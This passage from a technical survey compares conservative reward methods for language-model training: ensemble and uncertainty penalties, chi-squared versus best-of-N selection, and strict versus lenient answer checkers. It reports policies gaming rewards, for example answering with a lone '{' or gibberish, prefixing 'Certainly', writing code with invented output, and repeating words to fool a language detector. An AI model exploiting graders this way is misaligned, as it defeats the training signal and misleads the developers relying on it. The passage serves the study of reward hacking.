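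The minimum misranked pairs 2.4 percentage points more often than the mean did, and the variance penalty 0.8 points more often. On safety questions, the differences were 4.7 and 2.6 points. These are net figures, because a conservative rule may correct some of the mean's errors while introducing others. The pairs also come from a fixed benchmark, so they don't include the unusual answers that a policy produces when it optimizes a reward.

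All three ensemble rules kept the policy improving for longer than the single reward model did, but their best win rates were similar to or below its 49.1%. The conservative rules delayed overoptimization but did not produce a much better policy than stopping the single-model run at its peak would have. It therefore helps to compare peaks as well as final scores.

One reason may be that the ensemble's disagreement was a poor measure of unfamiliarity. Sun and colleagues found that it was about the same for ordinary chat as for mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. Their own reward model gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. Training tends to reduce σ when the model predicts a preference correctly and increase it when the model is wrong. The uncertainty u is the average overlap between the answer's score distribution and those of other recent answers. The reward subtracts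 a multiple of u from the mean, giving μ − λu. Unlike the ensemble's disagreement, u was higher on the unfamiliar subjects than on ordinary chat.

The overlap measure penalizes answers less when they stand out from the others. Suppose an answer is compared with others that all have μ = 0 and σ = 1. If it has the same μ and σ, it overlaps with them completely, so u = 1. If it has μ = 4 and σ = 1, u is only 0.14. With λ = 10, the value Sun and colleagues used, the penalties are 10 and 1.4 respectively. An excellent answer can therefore keep most of its advantage, but so can an exploit that the model scores highly with low uncertainty.

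The model's best win rate, 54.7%, was the highest in the test. With λ = 50, the penalty was so strong that the policy failed to learn a stable strategy, and the benefit disappeared. The 84.2% accuracy on RewardBench comes from μ without the penalty, so it doesn't show how many good answers the penalty would misrank.

More recently, *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) found almost no difference between the three ensemble rules. It tested four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters each on human judgments of helpfulness. The mean ranked 55.0% of pairs correctly, the minimum 54.8% and the variance penalty 54.6%, compared with 44.6% for a single reward model. Averaging therefore accounted for the whole gain in accuracy. This is weak evidence about better reward models, because the single model did worse than chance and the ensembles did only slightly better than chance.

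Fu and Xue's method trains several specialized copies of some of a reward model's layers, then merges them into one model and applies no uncertainty penalty. Its most accurate version ranked 57.6% of the same pairs correctly. When it was trained with at least four specialized copies at a time, it generally produced higher gold reward in reinforcement learning than the three ensemble rules, though that reward still declined after its peak. None of these papers directly measures how many good answers each rule would mark down during training.

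## Picking the best of many sampled answers

Best-of-N sampling is a good test of how much quality a conservative reward gives up, because every method chooses from the same kind of batch and, in mathematics, an answer key shows which answers are right. Two papers have tested different forms of pessimism on the GSM8K math problems. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how far selection can shift the overall distribution of answers. Yu and colleagues instead lower the score of each unfamiliar answer. They argue that limiting the overall shift is too conservative, because it rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual.

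### Why more samples can make the choice worse

Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's quality by ε², its mean squared error on answers from the starting model. Errors on rare answers hardly affect this average, but a large batch of samples is likely to include some rare ones.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. Ordinary answers make up 99% of what the model writes, and they are both worth 0.5 and scored 0.5. The other 1% are exploits, which are worth 0 but scored 1. The reward model is wrong only about the exploits, so its mean squared error ε² is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, and ε is 0.1. Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever the batch contains one, which happens 4% of the time with four answers, 63% with 100, and 99% with 500.

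More generally, if an answer turns up on average once in N samples, a reward model with error ε can overrate it by as much as ε√N. If that answer has the highest score, best-of-N returns it about 63% of the time. The possible loss therefore grows with √N until it reaches the full range of the reward.

When N is small, the risk is instead that the batch contains no good answer. Huang and colleagues describe this risk with a coefficient C, which is larger when coverage is worse. They choose a policy they would like to match and divide the probability of each of its answers under that policy by the answer's probability under the starting model. C is the average of this ratio over the policy's answers. If the policy always gives an answer that the starting model writes 1% of the time, C is 100.

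For best-of-N with a large enough batch, the regret (here, the shortfall in true reward compared with that policy) is at most a constant times

C·log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

The first term falls as N grows and the second rises, so the designer has to use the same setting both to find better answers, by raising N, and to limit gaming, by lowering it. Huang and colleagues proved that for any N there are cases, even with good coverage, in which the regret is roughly ε^(2/3) or more, which is much larger than ε when ε is small. Best-of-N does better if no single answer has to become much more than C times as likely. With a well-chosen N, it then comes close to the best that any method can do.

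### Restraining the whole distribution

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm uses a separate setting, β, to limit gaming. It aims for the distribution of answers that maximizes

average score − (β/2)(C − 1)

where C is now the coefficient for the answers that the algorithm itself returns. C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from the starting model.

Penalizing C is a form of pessimism because any policy's average score differs from its average true reward by at most ε√C. A policy that always returns the exploit in the example has C = 100, so its score can be wrong by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is its actual error. The penalty therefore accounts for uncertainty about the whole distribution of answers instead of about one answer.

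The best distribution under the chi-squared penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by (r − t)/β, or by zero if the score r is below t. The constant t makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under a KL penalty, the multiplier is proportional to e^(r/β), which grows much faster with the score. Reproducing the KL distribution by sampling can take about e^(1/β) answers, or 22,000 when β = 0.1, while the chi-squared distribution takes closer to 1/β.

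The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sample N answers, score them, and find the t that makes their average multiplier equal to 1.
2. Go through the answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. An answer with the highest possible score is certain to be accepted.
3. Return the first accepted answer.

In the example with β = 0.01, t is 0.495. The multiplier is 50.5 for an exploit and 0.5 for an ordinary answer, so the algorithm always accepts an exploit and accepts an ordinary answer about 1% of the time. Ordinary answers are 99 times as common, so it returns an exploit about half the time. With β = 0.1, the multipliers are 5.95 and 0.95, and the algorithm returns an exploit 6% of the time. A larger batch doesn't change these figures, because the algorithm stops at the first answer it accepts.

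Given enough samples, the regret is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

βC is the true reward that the restraint may sacrifice, and ε²/β is the loss from errors it doesn't prevent. The two are equal when β = ε/√C, and the regret is then at most proportional to ε√C. This guarantees a minimum level of performance, but if the method starts above that level, more samples can still reduce its performance to the minimum. The designer seldom knows ε or C for a given prompt, so in practice β needs tuning.

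### Two worlds with identical data

Huang and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better than this in every case. They considered methods that see only sampled answers, the answers' starting probabilities and their scores. For any such method and any C of at least 16 that the starting model allows, there is a case in which the regret is at least

¼√(C·ε²)

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 for C = 16 and 0.25 for C = 100.

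The second figure comes from a version of the example above in which the rare answer's true value is unknown. The ordinary answers are still worth 0.5, and the rare answer still scores 1. If the rare answer is excellent, it is worth 1 and the reward model is right about everything. If it is an exploit, it is worth 0 and the mean squared error is 0.01. The answers, probabilities and scores are the same in both cases, so any method must return the rare answer with the same probability, q, in both.

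If the rare answer is excellent, the best policy always returns it, and the method's regret is 0.5(1 − q). If it is an exploit, the best policy never returns it, and the regret is 0.5q. The two regrets add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. For C = 16, if the rare answer has a probability of 1/16, a score of 0.7 and a true value of either 0.7 or 0.3, the same reasoning gives a regret of at least 0.1 in one of the two cases. In their more general proof, Huang and colleagues give every answer the same score, then choose true rewards that are unfavourable to whatever the method does.

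| Method | Chance of returning the rare answer | True reward if it is excellent | True reward if it is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Best of 4 | 4% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Best of 100 | 63% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Best of 500 | 99% | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 6% | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Whatever a method gains in the world where the improvement is real, it loses in the exploit world. With β = 0.1, the chi-squared method loses almost nothing to the exploit but misses nearly all of the possible improvement. With β = 0.01, which is ε/√C here, its worst-case regret is within 0.003 of the minimum. Best-of-69 would do equally well in this example, but sampling more than 69 answers would make the result worse in the exploit world.

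Drawing more samples can't help the designer tell whether a rare answer is a genuine improvement or gaming, because it only repeats the same scores. The designer needs evidence about the answer's true value, such as an expert's judgment.

### What the restraint gained and lost

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a harder set of competition problems called MATH, and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions. They sampled about 20,000 answers to each question and tested four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for the language model Mistral-7B, compared with taking a single sample. OASST is the smallest of the reward models and ArmoRM the largest.

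| Reward model | GSM8K, chi-squared | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +4.2% | −12.1% | +10.3% | −20.1% |
| Gemma-RM | +25.4% | +22.5% | +46.2% | +47.5% |
| Llama-RM | +57.3% | +58.3% | +129.6% | +133.1% |
| ArmoRM | +53.2% | +63.7% | +91.4% | +102.1% |

With the OASST reward model, best-of-N did worse than taking a single answer, and the chi-squared method solved 18% more GSM8K problems than best-of-N. With ArmoRM, the chi-squared method solved about 6% fewer than best-of-N. That 6% difference is well outside the margin of error, but a similar difference on MATH is not.

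The comparison gave the chi-squared method an advantage because Huang and colleagues used its best-performing β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. As β approaches zero, the method should behave increasingly like best-of-N with a very large N, so trying smaller values of β might have narrowed the gap with ArmoRM.

The loss probably occurred because there was little gaming to prevent. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of one language model's answers to a single GSM8K problem. ArmoRM gave its highest scores to correct answers, so best-of-N would always choose a correct one if the batch was large enough. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be overly conservative when a reward model already underrates answers. The penalty depends on how much the distribution changes, so it applies whether or not the high scores are accurate.

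In many of the other comparisons, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to grading answers only as right or wrong. The ideal policy then makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor, and best-of-N is already close to optimal in that case. They expect a bigger difference when the grading also covers the reasoning, as it does for a proof.

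### Penalizing one answer at a time

The chi-squared multiplier depends only on an answer's score, so an exploit and an excellent answer with the same score become more likely by the same factor. Yu and colleagues object to this and want a penalty that falls more heavily on answers the reward model is likely to misjudge.

The uncertainty u is a small network's squared error in predicting features from the reward model's first ten layers. The network learns from the language model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, which don't need to be marked. The method selects the answer with the highest r − λu.

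The small network must not be too good at its task. Versions that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of the simpler ones, but selected less accurate answers: 78.4% to 80.2% were correct on GSM8K at the largest N, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that a better network also predicts the features of unusual answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones. So u partly reflects the choice of network and does not directly estimate how wrong the reward model is. The same is true of ensemble disagreement, which depends on how the designer trained the ensemble.

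An answer-level penalty can gain or lose much more than a distribution-level one. Suppose that 98% of answers are ordinary, 1% are excellent and 1% are exploits, with the same true values as before, and that both rare kinds score 1. Best-of-500 returns each rare kind about half the time, while the chi-squared method with β = 0.1 returns each about 6% of the time. Both methods give an average true reward of 0.5, the same as a single sample.

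Now let λ = 0.3, and let u be 0 for ordinary answers, 1 for excellent ones and 2 for exploits. The adjusted scores are then 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. Best-of-500 with this penalty returns an excellent answer 99% of the time, and the average true reward is almost 1. But if excellent answers are more unfamiliar than exploits, with u = 2 for excellent answers and 1 for exploits, best-of-500 returns an exploit 99% of the time and the average true reward falls to almost 0.

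The two-worlds argument also applies to the penalty. The two worlds differ only in the true value of the rare answer, so the answer's text, the reward model's features, and therefore u are the same in both. Yu and colleagues argue that real reward models fail in particular ways, which the models' features can reveal. They don't claim to do better in every possible case.

They also prove that their method beats best-of-N in a simplified setting, but the assumptions leave out the kind of answer that a conservative reward might wrongly reject. In this setting, answers are points drawn from a normal distribution, true quality depends only on familiar features, and the reward model's errors depend only on unfamiliar ones. The best answer in a batch is then, on average, no more unfamiliar than any other. Penalizing unfamiliarity therefore reduces quality by only a bounded amount, while the quality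 of the best available answer keeps growing with N.

In language models, by contrast, excellent answers are often unfamiliar. The theorem also doesn't reproduce the decline in true reward that the penalty is meant to prevent. If the reward model's errors vary as much as true quality does, best-of-N achieves 71% of the possible gain at every N, so true reward keeps rising as N grows.

### Results on three sets of problems

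Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They used problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), but trained the penalty only on GSM8K answers. Each cell in the table shows the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
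|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 81.3% / 80.3% | 82.6% / 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 12.3% / 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 22.9% / 22.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. It also raised the peak by 3.3 points, so it helped even when N was well chosen. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy with both scores improved at every increase in N, but their table shows a 1.5-point drop from the peak.

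On the other two sets, the penalty worked better without the reward model's score. The difference was largest on BigBench-Hard, where the answer the reward model scored highest was wrong 98% of the time at N = 512. Adding the reward model's score to the penalty cut accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's misleading preferences dominate its scores on problems much harder than those it learned from. Ignoring the reward was therefore the best defence in these tests, which stops all gaming but also gives up any real information in the scores.

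They varied the strength of the penalty on GSM8K by changing a weight w. After putting r and u on a common scale, they scored each answer as (1 − w)r − wu, which selects the same answers as r − λu with λ = w/(1 − w). The last column shows the results when the reward model's features are replaced with those of a randomly initialized network.

| Weight w | Equivalent λ | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 | Accuracy at N = 512, random features |
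|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | reward score ignored | 81.3% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Accuracy rises until w = 0.8 and then falls by about a point. An overly strong penalty should hold back genuine improvement, and this small fall is the only sign of that here. GSM8K is a poor test of this effect, because choosing answers by familiarity alone works almost as well. A designer also couldn't rely on w = 0.8 elsewhere, since ignoring the reward score worked better than using the combined score on the other two sets.

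Yu and colleagues also plotted results for the chi-squared method on GSM8K and describe their own method as more robust. Combining the two gave about the same stability as their penalty alone. The comparison measures overall accuracy, so it doesn't test their claim that the chi-squared method rejects answers that are better but slightly unusual. The ArmoRM result is stronger evidence that the chi-squared method can be too conservative, although it doesn't show that the lost answers were unusual.

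### Correct, familiar or well formatted?

Yu and colleagues conclude that their method distinguishes correct answers from those that only look sophisticated. Familiarity does predict correctness to some extent in these tests. The peak accuracies include N = 1, so a single answer to a BigBench-Hard problem was right at most about 17% of the time. Picking the most familiar of several answers raised this to 22.9%. But a method can improve accuracy this way without recognizing good reasoning if correct answers tend to look typical. That is especially likely on GSM8K, where most of the model's answers to the easier problems are correct.

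Formatting is another possible explanation. The GSM8K prompt required the final number to come at the end, after four hash signs. In the paper's main example, the reward model ranked a long answer about laundry first out of 1,000. The answer halved the wrong person's laundry, reached 50 instead of 100, and left out the required final line. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. The contrasting example, a short, correct answer to a question about rodents in a pet shop, included the final line and rose from 976th to first.

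The appendix has two more pairs, and this time both answers in a pair respond to the same question. Yu and colleagues present each pair as a wrong answer that the reward model overrates and a correct one that it underrates. One wrong answer treats a monthly interest rate as a yearly rate, and the other counts 50 birds on each of two days when 50 was the total for both. But only the correct answers have the final line with the hash signs, so the penalty could have ranked all of these answers as it did by checking for those signs.

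Formatting may not explain everything. At N = 512, the penalty alone reached 79.8% when the small network predicted the reward model's features and only 72.9% when it predicted random features. The reward model's features therefore contain something useful that random features don't, but this could be a better representation of the format, the reasoning or both.

The appendix also suggests that the penalty rejects some correct answers because of their format. Yu and colleagues found the penalty alone slightly too conservative at small N. They explain that most answers to easy problems are correct, but that some ignore the required format and the penalty filters those out. They don't report how many correct answers this affected. Their plots mark every answer to two problems as right or wrong, but they discuss only the wrong answers that the penalty marked down and the correct ones that it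 favoured.

As in the ensemble experiments, the researchers could measure the loss directly by counting the problems on which the penalty replaced a correct choice with a wrong one. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of format, they could compare the penalties on correct answers without the final line and wrong answers with it. If the penalty is lower for the wrong answers, it is mainly rewarding the format. Neither test would show how the penalty treats a correct solution that uses an unusual method. Testing that would require problems with several valid approaches and a judge able to recognize them.

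## Strict and lenient checkers of mathematical answers

In the best-of-N experiments, researchers used the answer key only to mark the results. Developers also use answer keys in training, where a program checks each final answer and returns the reward. The program can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Researchers have counted the two errors separately and found that strict checkers reject many right answers, and reject more of them as the model gets stronger. More lenient checkers often do better on fixed test data, but some fail in training because the model learns to write the wrong answers they accept.

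### Rules and models as checkers

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the policy writes several answers to each problem. The checker extracts the final result from each answer and compares it with the reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The most common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that score above the average become more likely. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

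A rule-based checker is a handwritten program. The simplest ones compare text, while others parse mathematical notation and test whether two expressions are equal. Rule-based checkers tend to be strict because they accept only the equivalences that someone thought to program. A model-based checker is a language model that reads both answers and judges whether they mean the same thing. Generative checkers write out their reasoning before the verdict, while discriminative checkers give only the verdict.

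### Right answers that rules reject

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on problems from four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o labeled each answer as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table shows the share of correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model, that each checker accepted.

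| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (compares text) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

About 99% or more of the answers the checkers accepted were right. One answer they rejected gave an angle as 45° when the reference answer was π/4, which is the same angle. On a set of general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers.

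The Hugging Face checker also rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. It accepted an average of 92% of the right answers from two models trained to reason at length. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the complex problems, whose answers rules often misjudge. A strict checker is therefore most likely to withhold reward for right answers when a model begins to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

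Many rejections do nothing to prevent gaming. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on the kinds of answer it was meant to handle.

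### What the rejections cost in training

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had written them in response to problems from Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 problems. Two larger language models marked the answers again and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were right. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

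The 38% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's answers. The paper doesn't give the share of right answers that the checker rejected. The model wrote four answers per problem, about a million in total. At most about 860,000 of them can therefore have been right, so the checker rejected at least a tenth of the right answers.

The most common cause was words in the reference or the model's answer. The next was formatting, such as a missing space, followed by notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

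These errors slowed learning by leaving some problems without any rewarded answer. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 difficult problems. At one early stage, Prime Verifier rejected every answer to half of the problems, but the larger models' marking showed that the policy had failed to solve only 35%. For the other 15% of problems, the policy had produced a right answer but learned nothing from it.

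Xu and colleagues then trained TinyV, a checker with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks the answers Prime Verifier rejects. It added 6% overhead to training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with each reward.

| Test | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% |

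The average gain is 2.6 points, but almost all of it comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to mark with rules. On the other three tests, the average gain is only 0.2 points, though it is 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model specialized in mathematics.

The training set contained only problems on which Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary training set. But the researchers also used Prime Verifier to mark the other three tests, and it may have rejected some correct answers the policy had learned to give. Testing a policy with the same strict checker used to train it can hide how much the checker reduced the policy's quality.

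### A more accurate checker that trained a worse model

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on a reward that combined the Hugging Face checker with a language model, which rechecked only the answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected. The models they tried as checkers included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model, and a version of it that they had fine-tuned for checking. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%.

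The table shows the best result from each run. The first two columns give average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and the third gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rules, then the general reasoning model | 57.3% | – | – |
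| Rules, then the fine-tuned version | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

The fine-tuned checker was better than the original on fixed data but worse as a reward. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the reward it gave surged, and GPT-4o's marks for the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the checker accepted. On the other two training sets, training with the checker gave worse results than rules alone, and on the science questions even the best result was below the untrained model's.

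Leniency did not always lead to gaming. General-Verifier, another fine-tuned checker, recognized even more of the wrongly rejected answers and produced better models than rules alone on all three training sets. The general reasoning model accepted meaningless symbols in 23.6% of deliberate attacks, but the policy never exploited this flaw in training. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was too weak to find it. A discriminative checker, xVerify-3B, resisted nearly all the attacks, and in training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Testing a checker with such attacks can reveal a weakness before a policy exploits it.

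### Combining the two error rates

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and set out a simple model of their effect. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

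J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If the checker's errors are random, the learning signal is proportional to J, because subtracting the group's average reward removes the reward that right and wrong answers have in common. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Suppose a strict checker has ρ⁺ = 0.01 and ρ⁻ = 0.30, so J = 0.69. A lenient one has ρ⁺ = 0.15 and ρ⁻ = 0.05, so J = 0.80. The lenient checker is better by this measure, although it accepts wrong answers 15 times as often. With real checkers, the stricter one can have the higher J. In measurements on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, for a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a J of about 0.50.

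Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that when J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change the final result. When J is negative, training makes wrong answers dominate. They tested this by randomly flipping the verdicts on Python programs written by a model that initially solved about 12.8% of the problems. Training with correct verdicts raised this to 20.8%. With J = 0 the model reached only 13.4%, and with J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. With a KL penalty, however, the theory predicts that some wrong answers remain permanently, and that more remain when J is lower.

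J doesn't fully determine the speed of learning either, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In large groups, the gap in average normalized reward between right and wrong answers is J/σ. The table gives this gap for the two invented checkers and the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

| Share of answers that are right | J/σ, strict | J/σ, lenient | Wrong among accepted, strict | Wrong among accepted, lenient |
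|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.56 | 1.90 | 11% | 59% |
| 50% | 1.44 | 1.61 | 1% | 14% |
| 90% | 1.43 | 2.38 | 0.2% | 2% |

On hard problems, the strict checker gives a stronger signal despite its lower J, because the lenient checker accepts more wrong answers than right ones. With only eight answers per group, the two signals are about equal, because the strict checker rejects every answer in about half of the groups.

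Rad and colleagues found that, at J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. This fits the first row of the table, since the model solved few problems when training began.

### Errors the policy can learn to make or avoid

The formula for J treats the error rates as fixed, but they depend on what the policy writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error systematic if it depends on the problem or on some property of the answer, such as its format. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid errors that depend on how it answers, but not random ones.

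Suppose the lenient checker's only false positives are answers that consist of a stray bracket, which it always accepts. At first, 15% of the policy's wrong answers are stray brackets. A bracket always earns a reward of 1, while a right answer earns 0.95 on average, so training favours the bracket. If all the wrong answers eventually become brackets, ρ⁺ rises from 0.15 to 1 and J falls from 0.80 to −0.05.

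Suppose the strict checker's false negatives all come from one notation it can't parse. The policy gets more reward by using another notation, so ρ⁻ falls from 0.30 towards 0 and J rises from 0.69 towards 0.99. Training pushes the policy towards false positives and away from false negatives, so the lenient checker can start with the higher J and still produce the worse model.

Egashira and colleagues tested both effects by adding errors to a perfect checker of decimal sums. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting every right answer that used a common notation for setting off formulas also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the notation. False positives did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", one model began its answers with the word, kept reasoning mostly correctly, and stopped improving at a lower level.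 When the word was "python", the model wrote code with invented output and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

The effect depended on how often the model already used the rewarded pattern and whether that pattern tended to accompany right answers. One version of the checker accepted any sum close enough to the right one in either direction. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it was stricter and began with fewer false positives, but it led to worse results, perhaps because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

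Policies don't always amplify natural false positives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that some faulty programs pass. The share of reward going to faulty programs didn't grow during training, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems was essentially unaffected.

### Random and systematic rejection

If a checker rejects 30% of correct answers at random, every kind of correct answer earns an average reward of 0.7, so training doesn't favor one kind over another. But a checker that always rejects one kind of correct answer gives that kind no reward, so training makes it rarer.

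Egashira and colleagues took this to an extreme by rejecting every answer in English. Almost all right answers initially earned no reward, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. The other learned to fool the language detector by repeating English words. A graph of the first model's accuracy would show only a delay, not the switch from English to Chinese. Little is lost when the rejected form is just a notation, but the loss is greater if the rejected answers are more useful to readers or come from a different method.

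Training can lose valid approaches even with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that the policy settles on whichever kind of right answer was most common at the start. A checker that systematically rejects some kinds of right answer can change which one the policy settles on.

The policy can't always avoid rejection by changing how it writes. If the checker rejects every answer in some area of mathematics, the policy learns nothing from those problems, and Egashira and colleagues note that training on them can at best level off. The natural errors in the TinyV study may also be hard to avoid, because a policy never sees the reference answer and the form that matches it can differ between problems. That could explain why correcting those errors improved the final model, whereas the artificial rejections mostly caused delays.

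Researchers disagree about whether it is worse for a checker to be too lenient or too strict. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain access-control decisions, a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. Checkers that were too lenient did more damage per unit of error than those that were too strict, but the size of the difference didn't replicate reliably. They also cite a study of GSM8K that added random errors and found that rejecting correct answers did more damage than accepting wrong ones.

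### Attempts to reduce both errors

A hybrid checker like those above accepts an answer if either the rules or the model accepts it. If the two invented checkers made their errors independently, a hybrid of them would have a ρ⁻ of only 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, but its ρ⁺ would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.85, or about 0.16. Its J would be 0.83, higher than for either checker alone. However, it would still accept every wrong answer that the lenient checker accepts. Requiring both checkers to accept would nearly eliminate false positives but raise ρ⁻ to 0.335, giving a J of 0.66.

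The general reasoning model shows the same trade-off. On Skywork-OR1, adding it to the rules raised the share of right answers accepted from 87.7% to 90.3% and lowered the share of accepted answers that were right from 98.8% to 95.4%. Adding General-Verifier instead raised the first figure to 97.6% and lowered the second only to 98.0%. A sufficiently accurate second checker can therefore recover most of the lost right answers while accepting few additional wrong ones, provided the policy doesn't learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi point out that the TinyV paper doesn't report how often TinyV itself accepts wrong answers.

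Another approach is to look for a checker's flaws before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) borrows fuzzing from software testing, where engineers feed a program many altered inputs to make it fail. Ray's system generates variations on right and wrong answers, such as an answer that contradicts itself or mentions the right number without giving it as the final result. It then compares the checker's verdicts with those of a stricter checker.

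In one test, a deliberately lenient checker that accepted the first number it found in an answer passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and tightening the numerical comparison reduced it to zero. Ray also tested two existing tools on 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of the wrong answers, and a stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none.

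Both tools accepted all 40 right answers, and the more lenient one also accepted 10 wrong answers. Ray describes this as a tradeoff because the stricter tool accepted fewer answers, but in this test the extra strictness excluded only wrong ones. The result might not hold for a wider range of valid formats, and Ray warns that excessive strictness can increase false negatives. Xin's rewrites test for that error. Using both methods before training would measure ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, but only for the kinds of answer that the tests include.

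### How far the comparison with uncertainty penalties holds

A strict checker and an uncertainty penalty can both withhold reward from a right answer that looks unusual. They may withhold more as the policy improves, because better answers are more likely to differ from what the designer anticipated. They also train the policy to give answers that the checker can parse or that the reward model can score with little uncertainty.

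But a strict checker rejects 45° because nobody programmed the conversion, and it would do so even if everyone were certain the answer was right. An uncertainty penalty only lowers an answer's reward, so a good enough answer can still rank first, whereas a rejected answer gets no reward. With no λ to reduce, the designer has to add a rule or get a second opinion, as a hybrid checker does by treating each rejection as provisional.

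The credit-score cutoff is a closer match, since only answers that pass earn any reward. A right answer must also be in an acceptable form, much as a creditworthy applicant must still raise her score to get a loan. Once a policy has learned the form, this requirement may have little effect on its reward, but it is a disadvantage for users who need the answer in another form.

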